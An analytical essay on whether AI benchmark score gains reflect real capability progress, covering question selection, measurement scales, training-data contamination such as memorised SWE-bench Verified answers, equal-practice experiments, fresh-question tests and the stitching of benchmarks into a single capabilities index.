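In Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the model failed 71% of the problems on its first attempt. A second attempt added 5.4 percentage points, so it solved about 8% of its earlier failures. As a rough estimate, then, GPT-5's score on a benchmark built from those failures would have risen from zero to about 8% on a second attempt by chance alone. A gain of that size would matter a lot when comparing two models a few points apart, but it is far too small to explain scores of 90%.

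Authors can remove this effect by running the old models again on the finished test. But a rerun doesn't help when the questions depend on a quirk of the models used to select them, because a model without the quirk will score much better even if it is no more capable overall. According to the forum post, some of the weaknesses a benchmark exposes are almost arbitrary, so a minor improvement can look like radical progress.

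### Mastered tests drop out

Epoch AI says it started with GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and already popular. As models mastered the MATH problems, it added Mock AIME, which is harder. It also added FrontierMath.

Switching to new tests as old ones saturate is a sensible way to compare current models, but it distorts the view of long-run progress. Scores climb fastest between a test's floor and its ceiling, so anyone who follows the newest unsaturated tests will nearly always see some score rising steeply, whether underlying improvement is speeding up or slowing down. Once testers drop a benchmark, they also may not notice if later models get worse at it.

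Eriksson and colleagues explain that researchers often introduce a new benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, the benchmark may become a standard too, even if nobody intended that. Tests on which a famous model did well are probably more likely to stay in use than tests on which no model made progress.

However, dropping old tests can't raise the scores on a test that stays the same. For example, later decisions about which benchmarks to run can't explain the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Mock AIME. This kind of selection is a serious problem for claims about the pace of improvement, but not for the claim that later models are better at the tasks tested.

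### Why test authors chose cheap stand-ins

We could learn more about jobs and the economy from benchmark scores if benchmarks had consisted of real work from the start. An essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' own views, suggests that researchers didn't build such tests because they underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, people working on language models tended not to think of them as capable of economically useful work, so it made sense to test them on simple, cheap substitutes. The models then improved so quickly that the substitutes were out of date before researchers replaced them.

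Test authors still make this mistake. Adamczewski planned MirrorCode as a very hard benchmark, but before its release, models could already do many of the tasks from the project's early phase.

By contrast, Adamczewski would have expected in 2020 that a model able to answer GPQA-style questions would affect the economy much more than models did when they scored around 50%. Burnham replies that the effects have been large, pointing to the enormous investment in AI and the growing revenue from customers. Burnham also thinks people expected too much from the scores, since GPQA never tested whether a model could do a scientist's job.

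The essay's explanation removes one argument for the artefact view, that the gap between high scores and modest economic effects is a sign that models improved less than the scores suggest. If benchmark authors chose easy substitutes for real work because they expected slow progress, the same gap would appear even if models were improving quickly. But the scores still measure only performance on the substitutes, not on real work.

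### What would refute the artefact view

The correlations between benchmarks in different fields are not enough to refute this view, because those benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers. A new record on another such benchmark wouldn't be enough either.

A better test would draw tasks at random from many occupations, have experts judge the results where a program can't, and give the same tasks to models from several years. If success rose about as fast on the hard-to-grade tasks as on the checkable ones, the main claim of the artefact view would be wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. That result fits the critics' view, but a trial at a single date can't show how fast models have improved at such work.

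Burnham suggests using hidden tests in unrelated fields, such as routine office work and video games, to see whether scores rise at the same time. If they did, it would be much harder to attribute the gains to selection or coaching. Burnham admits that a developer might still happen to buy training material that closely resembles one of the hidden tests.

Control experiments can rule out particular explanations. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that its abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans had been reading people's faces, because the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight.

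Similar controls are possible for benchmarks. If newer models lead because benchmark authors choose questions that older models fail, the lead should shrink on questions chosen without looking at any model's mistakes. If they lead because of coaching, it should shrink on new questions of the same kind. A lead that remained in both checks would show real improvement on that kind of task, but tests of other work would still be needed to show how far the improvement extends.

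## The view that models improve but the pace cannot be measured

If newer models kept their lead on fresh questions, after equal preparation and in every kind of work, we would know that they are better but not whether they improved more in 2026 than in 2025. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure lets us compare such gains. Lizka Vaintrob (2026) made a similar argument some months earlier in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. Both accept that scores can roughly rank models. But they argue that the distance between two scores doesn't show how far apart two models are, so a chart of scores can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

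The dispute matters in practice because some AI companies refer to the pace of progress in their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes an Anthropic threshold that depends on "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate the company would expect without much help from AI in its research. The paper estimates the normal rate by fitting a trend line to benchmark scores. If Lewis and Vaintrob are right, whether the rate has doubled can depend on the choice of scale.

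### Order, distance and ratio

The argument relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurement scales. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this classification to AI, and distinguishes the scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing their meaning.

| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
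| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | Model B is better than model A |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Moving the zero; making every unit larger or smaller by the same factor | Models improved twice as much this year as last year |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Making every unit larger or smaller by the same factor | Model B is twice as capable as model A |

A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. In Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 36 degrees, so the ratio is the same. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat.

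Describing progress as steady, accelerating or slowing means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires at least an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. A ranking of models is enough to say that they have stopped improving, because stretching the scale can change the size of a gain but cannot reduce it to zero.

Benchmark scores are on a ratio scale, so a model that scores 20% has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 10%. But people rarely care about the number of correct answers for its own sake.

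### From the score to what people care about

Lewis points out that anyone who uses a benchmark to judge progress makes two inferences, first from the score to the ability tested, and then from that ability to whatever they care about. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better. Even a perfect measure of skill at test questions might be a poor guide to skill at mathematical research.

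Sometimes a measurement shows both who is better and by how much. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. In football, a coach can time players' running precisely, and faster players are better if all else is equal, but their ability at football doesn't rise in proportion to their speed. A measurement loosely related to an ability is usually enough to rank people, but the relationship has to be almost exact to show how far apart they are.

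The value of an extra benchmark point also depends on what the system is used for. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts might already transform science.

Vaintrob compares benchmarks to funhouse mirrors, which stretch some regions and squeeze others. Benchmark designers determine how many points each improvement is worth when they choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. A 20-point gain on a FrontierMath set of 300 problems means the model solved 60 more of them. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

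Even which of two models is better can be unclear. When Vaintrob wrote, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to rank differently on FrontierMath depending on the difficulty of the problems. One seemed to solve about 40% of the easier tiers and 20% of the hardest, while the other solved 60% and 5%.

### One set of scores, several trends

Three models released a year apart might score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same test. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, here 1, 4 and 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds.

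| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First year's gain | Second year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 80% | 95% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Errors | 50% | 20% | 5% | 2.5 times fewer | 4 times fewer |

The second year's gain was half the first year's in percentage points but about 12% larger in log-odds. Errors also fell by a larger factor in the second year. In plain odds, the gain grew fivefold, from 3 to 15. A safety rule that applies when the pace doubles would apply only if progress were measured in plain odds.

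*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the right scale depends on what a person values, such as cutting errors by orders of magnitude. A specific purpose can determine which scale to use. Suppose a customer needs ten such tasks in a row done without a mistake, and the tasks are independent. The three models would manage this about 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time, so the second upgrade is worth far more to this customer than the first. A customer who instead checks every answer and corrects the wrong ones by hand saves 30 corrections per hundred tasks with the first upgrade and only 15 with the second. A claim about "AI capability" in general doesn't specify either purpose, so it doesn't determine the scale.

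### How psychologists have argued about this

Traditional IQ tests rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers chose this scale.

Many newer tests use item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

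P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

One more unit of ability then adds one unit to the log-odds of answering any question correctly. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) states that item response theory puts ability on an interval scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers must fix both by convention. That is harmless in itself, since the same is true of Celsius. It is harder to establish whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability.

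Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has long argued that his field assumes attributes such as ability differ by amounts that we can add and compare, which is not necessarily true of things we can rank. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argued that psychologists had failed to test this basic hypothesis and made this worse by not noticing the failure. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, adds that no psychological theory explains what would make one question require exactly twice as much ability as another.

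Michell also describes a paradox in the Rasch model, which gets its distances from people's inconsistency, such as when an able person misses an easy question. If testers could remove all error, each person would pass every question up to some difficulty and fail every harder one. The results would give a perfect order but no distances. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears.

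Lewis suggests a possible answer, which is that if success on a question is really a matter of chance, inconsistency carries information about ability and isn't just measurement error. This seems plausible for language models, which may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next, as GPT-5 did on FrontierMath.

The main reply to Michell is *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004), which points out that researchers routinely test item response models against data and often reject them. Such a test can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity from other assumptions, such as that a single ability determines the answers, but no scientific test isolates a single hypothesis. Michell (2004) responded in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models. Michell (2008)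 argues that a good fit proves little, because test makers discard the questions that fit badly.

AI researchers haven't selected their benchmarks to fit such a model, but they still face the problem that several curves fit the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, assumes that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, and smooths the line into an S-curve. According to Lewis, the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at both ends accounted for 86.8%. Yet the gains in the example above shrink on the straight line and grow on the S-curve.

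Distances between levels of ability could exist even if we don't know them, but Michell later argued that there are none. Larroulet Philippi examines this argument in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. According to Michell, hard maths questions require different kinds of skill from easy ones, so the step from easy to medium may not be comparable with the step from medium to hard. Larroulet Philippi replies that if maths ability were only a collection of skills, we often couldn't even rank two students who had learned different ones. Ranking the two Gemini models raises the same difficulty.

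Larroulet Philippi proposes instead to treat an ability as a hidden quantity that causes the answers, and then test that hypothesis. In 1935 the seismologist Charles Richter based a scale of earthquake size on the largest swing of a standard seismometer, corrected for distance. The scale implied that readings from different stations should yield the same magnitude for the same earthquake, which Richter could check. Similarly, a scale of AI capability would have to give a model about the same value whether researchers used easy benchmarks or hard ones. Passing this test would be only a first step, as it was for Richter, and Larroulet Philippi thinks most human sciences have done little of this work.

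Lewis allows that AI measurement could develop as temperature measurement did, with scientists improving their instruments and theories together. AI models are also easier to experiment on than people, since they don't get tired and researchers can reset them. But AI has few equivalents of the freezing and boiling points of water, which scientists used as fixed points to calibrate thermometers.

### Winning odds, prediction error and money

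Some measures of AI already have real units. For games, the Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength, s, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A commenter on Vaintrob's essay proposed treating each benchmark as a set of matches between AI models and rating the models by strength. Doubling a model's strength would double its odds of winning against any opponent, and a model with zero strength would always lose. Chess's Elo ratings are a logarithmic version of this scale, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

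This rating measures how reliably one model beats another, but not by how much. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's in the first case and close to it in the second, though neither person's productivity has changed. Similarly, the best chess programs never lose to people, but it would be odd to conclude that they are infinitely better.

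Prediction error also has a unit, the bit. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its error is one bit if it gave the correct token a probability of one half, or two bits if it gave one quarter. This measures how well the model predicts text. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which is weakly related to human intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also notes that researchers can transform the error in different ways before they plot it, so they still have to choose a scale.

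Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* treats growing revenue as evidence that AI has become substantially more useful. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements of its annualised revenue, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Revenue also depends on prices, sales, the available computing power and how quickly customers change their habits, so this fivefold rise doesn't mean that the models became five times as capable.

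Lewis still considers economic measures the least bad, because they are closest to what people care about. People can easily see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but not why a capabilities index of 300 would. Even a trend measured in a clear unit may not last, however. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would match the rest of the world economy in about three years.

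Vaintrob is also fairly comfortable with time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time it takes a human. Lewis doubts that time horizons rise in proportion to ability.

### How much the choice of scale matters

A commenter on Lewis's essay asked for a sensitivity test, which checks whether a result holds when the assumptions change. For example, researchers could recalculate Epoch AI's index with a different curve, or score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and see whether the index still sped up in 2024. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain with a different curve and weaken only slightly with older benchmarks, but would not take this as confirmation. Lewis would consider the disappearance of the speed-up much stronger evidence against it than its persistence would be in its favor.

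Lewis bases the critique on the point that no statistical test can settle what "capability" means. That is true, but it makes the critique hard to refute. Simulating different curves, as Lewis suggests, is a fairer test. An acceleration means little if slight changes to the curves can create or remove it, but the critique matters less in practice if only extreme changes can do so.

OpenAI's scores on Mock AIME allow a rough check of this kind. They rose from 1% to 6% in 14 months, then to 73% in the next seven.

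| Measure | How many times faster the second period was, per month |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 27 |
| Log-odds | 4 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 48 |

All three scales show an acceleration on this test, but its size varies greatly between them. On a scale that showed a constant pace, the rise from 1% to 6% would have to be twice as large as the rise from 6% to 73%. That is possible so close to the test's floor, but anyone proposing such a scale would need evidence for it.

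Lewis accepts that people can sometimes compare the sizes of differences without a unit. The United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, though nobody can say how many times more. People may be able to recognise large changes in the pace of AI progress in the same way. The claim that progress is steady is harder to defend, because it means that the gains in different years were about equal, and a modest change of scale can make equal gains unequal.

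A commenter on Vaintrob's essay suggested that a warped scale might still help with forecasting if past scores form a straight line on it. The line may well predict next year's score, but not how much more useful a model with that score will be.

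## Whether the gains survive new questions and equal preparation

Part of newer models' lead over older ones could come from better preparation for the tests, though people arguing over scales assume that the newer models are better.

Researchers agree that contamination, where test questions or answers appear in the training data, spoils a test. Training on the test task means using similar material, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions, but not the benchmark's own. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

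New questions of the same kind can expose contamination, because no model can have memorised them. Models that have practised that kind of question still have an advantage, so a fair comparison also requires giving the older models the same practice.

Developers usually try to keep test questions out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near copies and text with similar meaning. Simpler filters check only for matching text, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that they miss paraphrased questions. Test material can also enter the training data through a training set derived from the benchmark.

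### New problems for a school maths test

GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, came out in 2021, and by June 2024 the reported scores of the top models were above 95%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked how much of this was memory by writing a matching test, GSM1k. One of its problems is to find the price at which someone must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

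Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without help from AI, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

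The comparison works only if the tests are equally hard. When people had to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
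| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both tests. The size of a drop is less certain because it varies with the worked examples in the instructions. With a different set of examples, Llama's drop shrank to 2.3 points and Gemini's grew to 3.5.

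Memorisation explains part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it, tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, though the model showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training revealed how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves.

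Mistral's smaller models scored lower on the new questions, but Mistral Large did not. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for only its largest model. They lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers.

Contamination could therefore inflate a score on this test by several points, but it could not explain the rise over the years. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored below 1% on both tests, and GPT-4o scored about 93% on both. However, training a model on huge numbers of similar word problems would also have raised its score on GSM1k.

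### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was harder to dismiss in programming, because SWE-bench Verified took its problems and solutions from public code. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because it had faulty tests and models had memorized some of the answers.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The hidden tests for one of them required a new parameter, edit_only, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1.

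OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem on the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Each of the three models reproduced the official repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. For the Django login bug, GPT-5.2 needed only a single line from the description to write out the two lines that Django's programmers had added. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions.

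The two faults made each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't mention, a model that works out its own solution fails, but one that has memorized the official solution passes. Scores above the legitimate ceiling of roughly 84% would therefore partly measure memorization.

The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The evidence it published doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it includes striking examples of models remembering problems but not how many problems they remembered or how many points this added to their scores. A six-point gain on this benchmark may mean little, but nobody can say how much of the much larger earlier rise was real improvement.

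This evidence also does not contradict the GSM1k result. Zhang and colleagues measured how much models' scores fell on new questions, while OpenAI tested whether models remembered old ones, and a model can remember an answer that it could also have worked out. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where its probing found fewer and milder cases of remembered answers and no complete fix reproduced word for word.

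### The same practice for old and new models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same practice and tested them again to find out how much of the newer models' lead came from practice. They used 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All were base models, which have not yet been trained to hold a conversation.

The researchers counted a model as new if its developer trained it after November 2023. Around then, developers began reporting practices that help with benchmarks. The makers of Qwen mixed instructions and answers into the training text, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores.

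Training with more computing also raises scores, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated its effect from that of a model's date:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score a model would get by guessing, and C is the amount of computing used to train it. Below a threshold c, models only guess, and above it their scores rise at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computing. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

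They then trained every model a little further on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before testing on GSM8K. The older models gained far more, and some rose from chance level to well above it. The newer models' lead fell to about zero on both tests. The GSM8K estimate is rough, though. In a related analysis, the remaining lead was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true lead of about six points.

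In a control experiment using only older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave one copy of each model practice and left another copy alone. The practised copies outscored the others by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones, and the gap disappeared once both groups had practised.

They also changed the format of the questions. HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC Challenge (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) consists of school-level questions. Testers normally score both by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no significant lead. When the same questions listed the possible answers as options A to D, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher. On MMLU itself, their lead disappeared when the test did not list the options.

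So most of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge. Contamination is unlikely to explain the lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

On five harder benchmarks, the same practice removed the newer models' lead on GPQA and the reasoning test MuSR, but only reduced it on the other three. The newer models kept a lead of 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and about two thirds of their lead on the hardest problems in MATH. The practice material may not have suited these tests, since most of its questions had four options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

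### How far this result applies to today's models

Even after equal practice, models trained with more computing scored higher, and developers have used far more computing in each generation since 2021. The experiment compares models at the same level of computing, so it doesn't cast doubt on the improvement that came from using more. It weakens the narrower claim that developers had learned to get much more ability out of the same computing. By one measure, equal practice reduced that progress to about a sixth of its apparent size.

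The models were also small and old by the standards of 2026. The newest dated from June 2024, and none used the long written reasoning that raised scores so much from late 2024. The results were similar for 36 chat models, but those came from the same period.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment with today's leading models, because the companies keep the models and their training data private. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the advantage from private practice material could be hard to correct for. With a few hundred thousand examples, models from 2023 caught up at school arithmetic. A similar number seems very unlikely to bring them level with GPT-6 Astra on research-level mathematics, but this is a guess, because nobody has tried it.

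Whether practice produces a real gain depends on what the model learns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became common among athletes.

Skill at picking a letter from a list is of little use outside exams, but GSM8K is supposed to measure skill at word problems. If a newer model is better at them, that is an improvement for someone choosing a model, even if an older model could have been given the same practice.

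Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend routinely giving all models the same training before a test. They note that even existing benchmarks meant to measure similar skills rank models in contradictory ways.

### Reworded and new questions in 2026

If models scored well by remembering a question's exact wording, small changes to the question should lower their scores. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 100 questions from each of six established tests. They asked each question in 24 ways, for example by paraphrasing it, adding stray characters or changing the worked examples.

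On the easiest test, which asks whether a review is positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time. They gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if their errors were random. Across all the tests, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. This is evidence that the models don't depend on exact wording. However, a model may still recall a memorised answer when a question is paraphrased, and the sample included none of the closed models that lead most benchmarks.

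New questions are a stronger check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of tasks that people find easy, with questions that Google researchers wrote between May and July 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The researchers keep 432 of the 544 questions private.

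The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. At least three of four people solved each original. Every model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated two main scores. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

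One wrong answer greatly lowers the strict score. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to a question. If one of the six is wrong, only five of those choices avoid it, so the chance of choosing four correct answers is one third. A model that answers everything else in the group correctly has 23 right answers out of 24, which gives it an ordinary score of 96% but a strict score of 33%.

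The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98%. Their strict scores averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did about as well on the variants as on the original questions, so the gap does not mean that they knew the originals and failed on the variants. Most groups with an error had only one wrong answer, and about three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

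A model relying on memory would solve the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accept a false premise. Only 8% of the wrong answers were errors of these kinds.

People also make slips. Working without tools, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the ones people found hardest. If slips were random, someone with that accuracy would get four such questions in a row right about 68% of the time. An average of 86% therefore doesn't prove that the best models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants, so people and models can't be compared directly.

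They also ran older models on the same questions. This comparison is biased because they had kept only questions that at least one of several models available at the time, such as GPT-5.5, got wrong at least once. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not among those models, so they are a fairer basis for comparison. The table shows each model at the highest reasoning effort they tested.

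| Older and newer model | Ordinary score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 87.2% → 97.3% | 54.2% → 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 81.3% → 91.2% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 66.6% → 91.7% | 32.9% → 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | 75.9% → 74.8% | 28.6% → 25.6% |

Three of the four newer models did much better than their predecessors on questions that were new when the researchers wrote them. The exception is Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Some bias may remain, because GPT-5.6 probably shares some weaknesses with GPT-5.5.

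The newer models may also have been trained more on tasks like these. Kelly and colleagues took their first ideas for question types from AI mistakes shared widely on social media, where developers could also see them. New questions make contamination an unlikely explanation for the gains, but they don't rule out training on similar tasks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are the strictest check on memorisation, because they have no known answer to memorise. In 2026, AI models settled several famous ones in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

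In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other formulas of this kind can recover the original list. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. Mathematicians can check such a counterexample by working out the determinant and confirming that two different lists give the same result. In *A digestion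 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers: the determinant and the permanent, which is the same sum without the minus signs. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that no such limit holds for the permanent. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

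No model could have copied these results from its training data. An obscure "open" problem may have a forgotten solution in an old journal, but so many mathematicians had worked on these questions that this is hardly credible here. The models learned from published methods, as mathematicians do, but using known methods to reach a new result is not recall. These results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat answers they have seen.

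The results are much weaker evidence about the effect of practice, because developers can train models on enormous numbers of mathematics problems that a program can grade. A program can also check a counterexample or a Lean proof, so the breakthroughs fit the view that AI improves fastest where its work is easiest to grade.

Announced solutions to previously unsolved problems also can't show how fast models are improving. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but rarely how many others they tried or what the attempts cost. Each problem also works only once as a test, because later models can learn the published solution. A tester could measure a success rate by running every new model on a fixed collection of unsolved problems, such as Epoch AI's, and publishing the failures too. Even then, the problems left for later models would tend to be harder.

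## Whether different tests can be joined into one trend

No single benchmark covers the whole period from 2021 to 2026, so researchers have tried stitching several together. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on several benchmarks as links. The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anyone who wants to argue that AI progress has been steady or has sped up over several years will probably start with a chart of this index.

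### How stitching works

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one test with another.

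Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 27% when its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

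This method applies item response theory, from psychology, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model's answers had changed.

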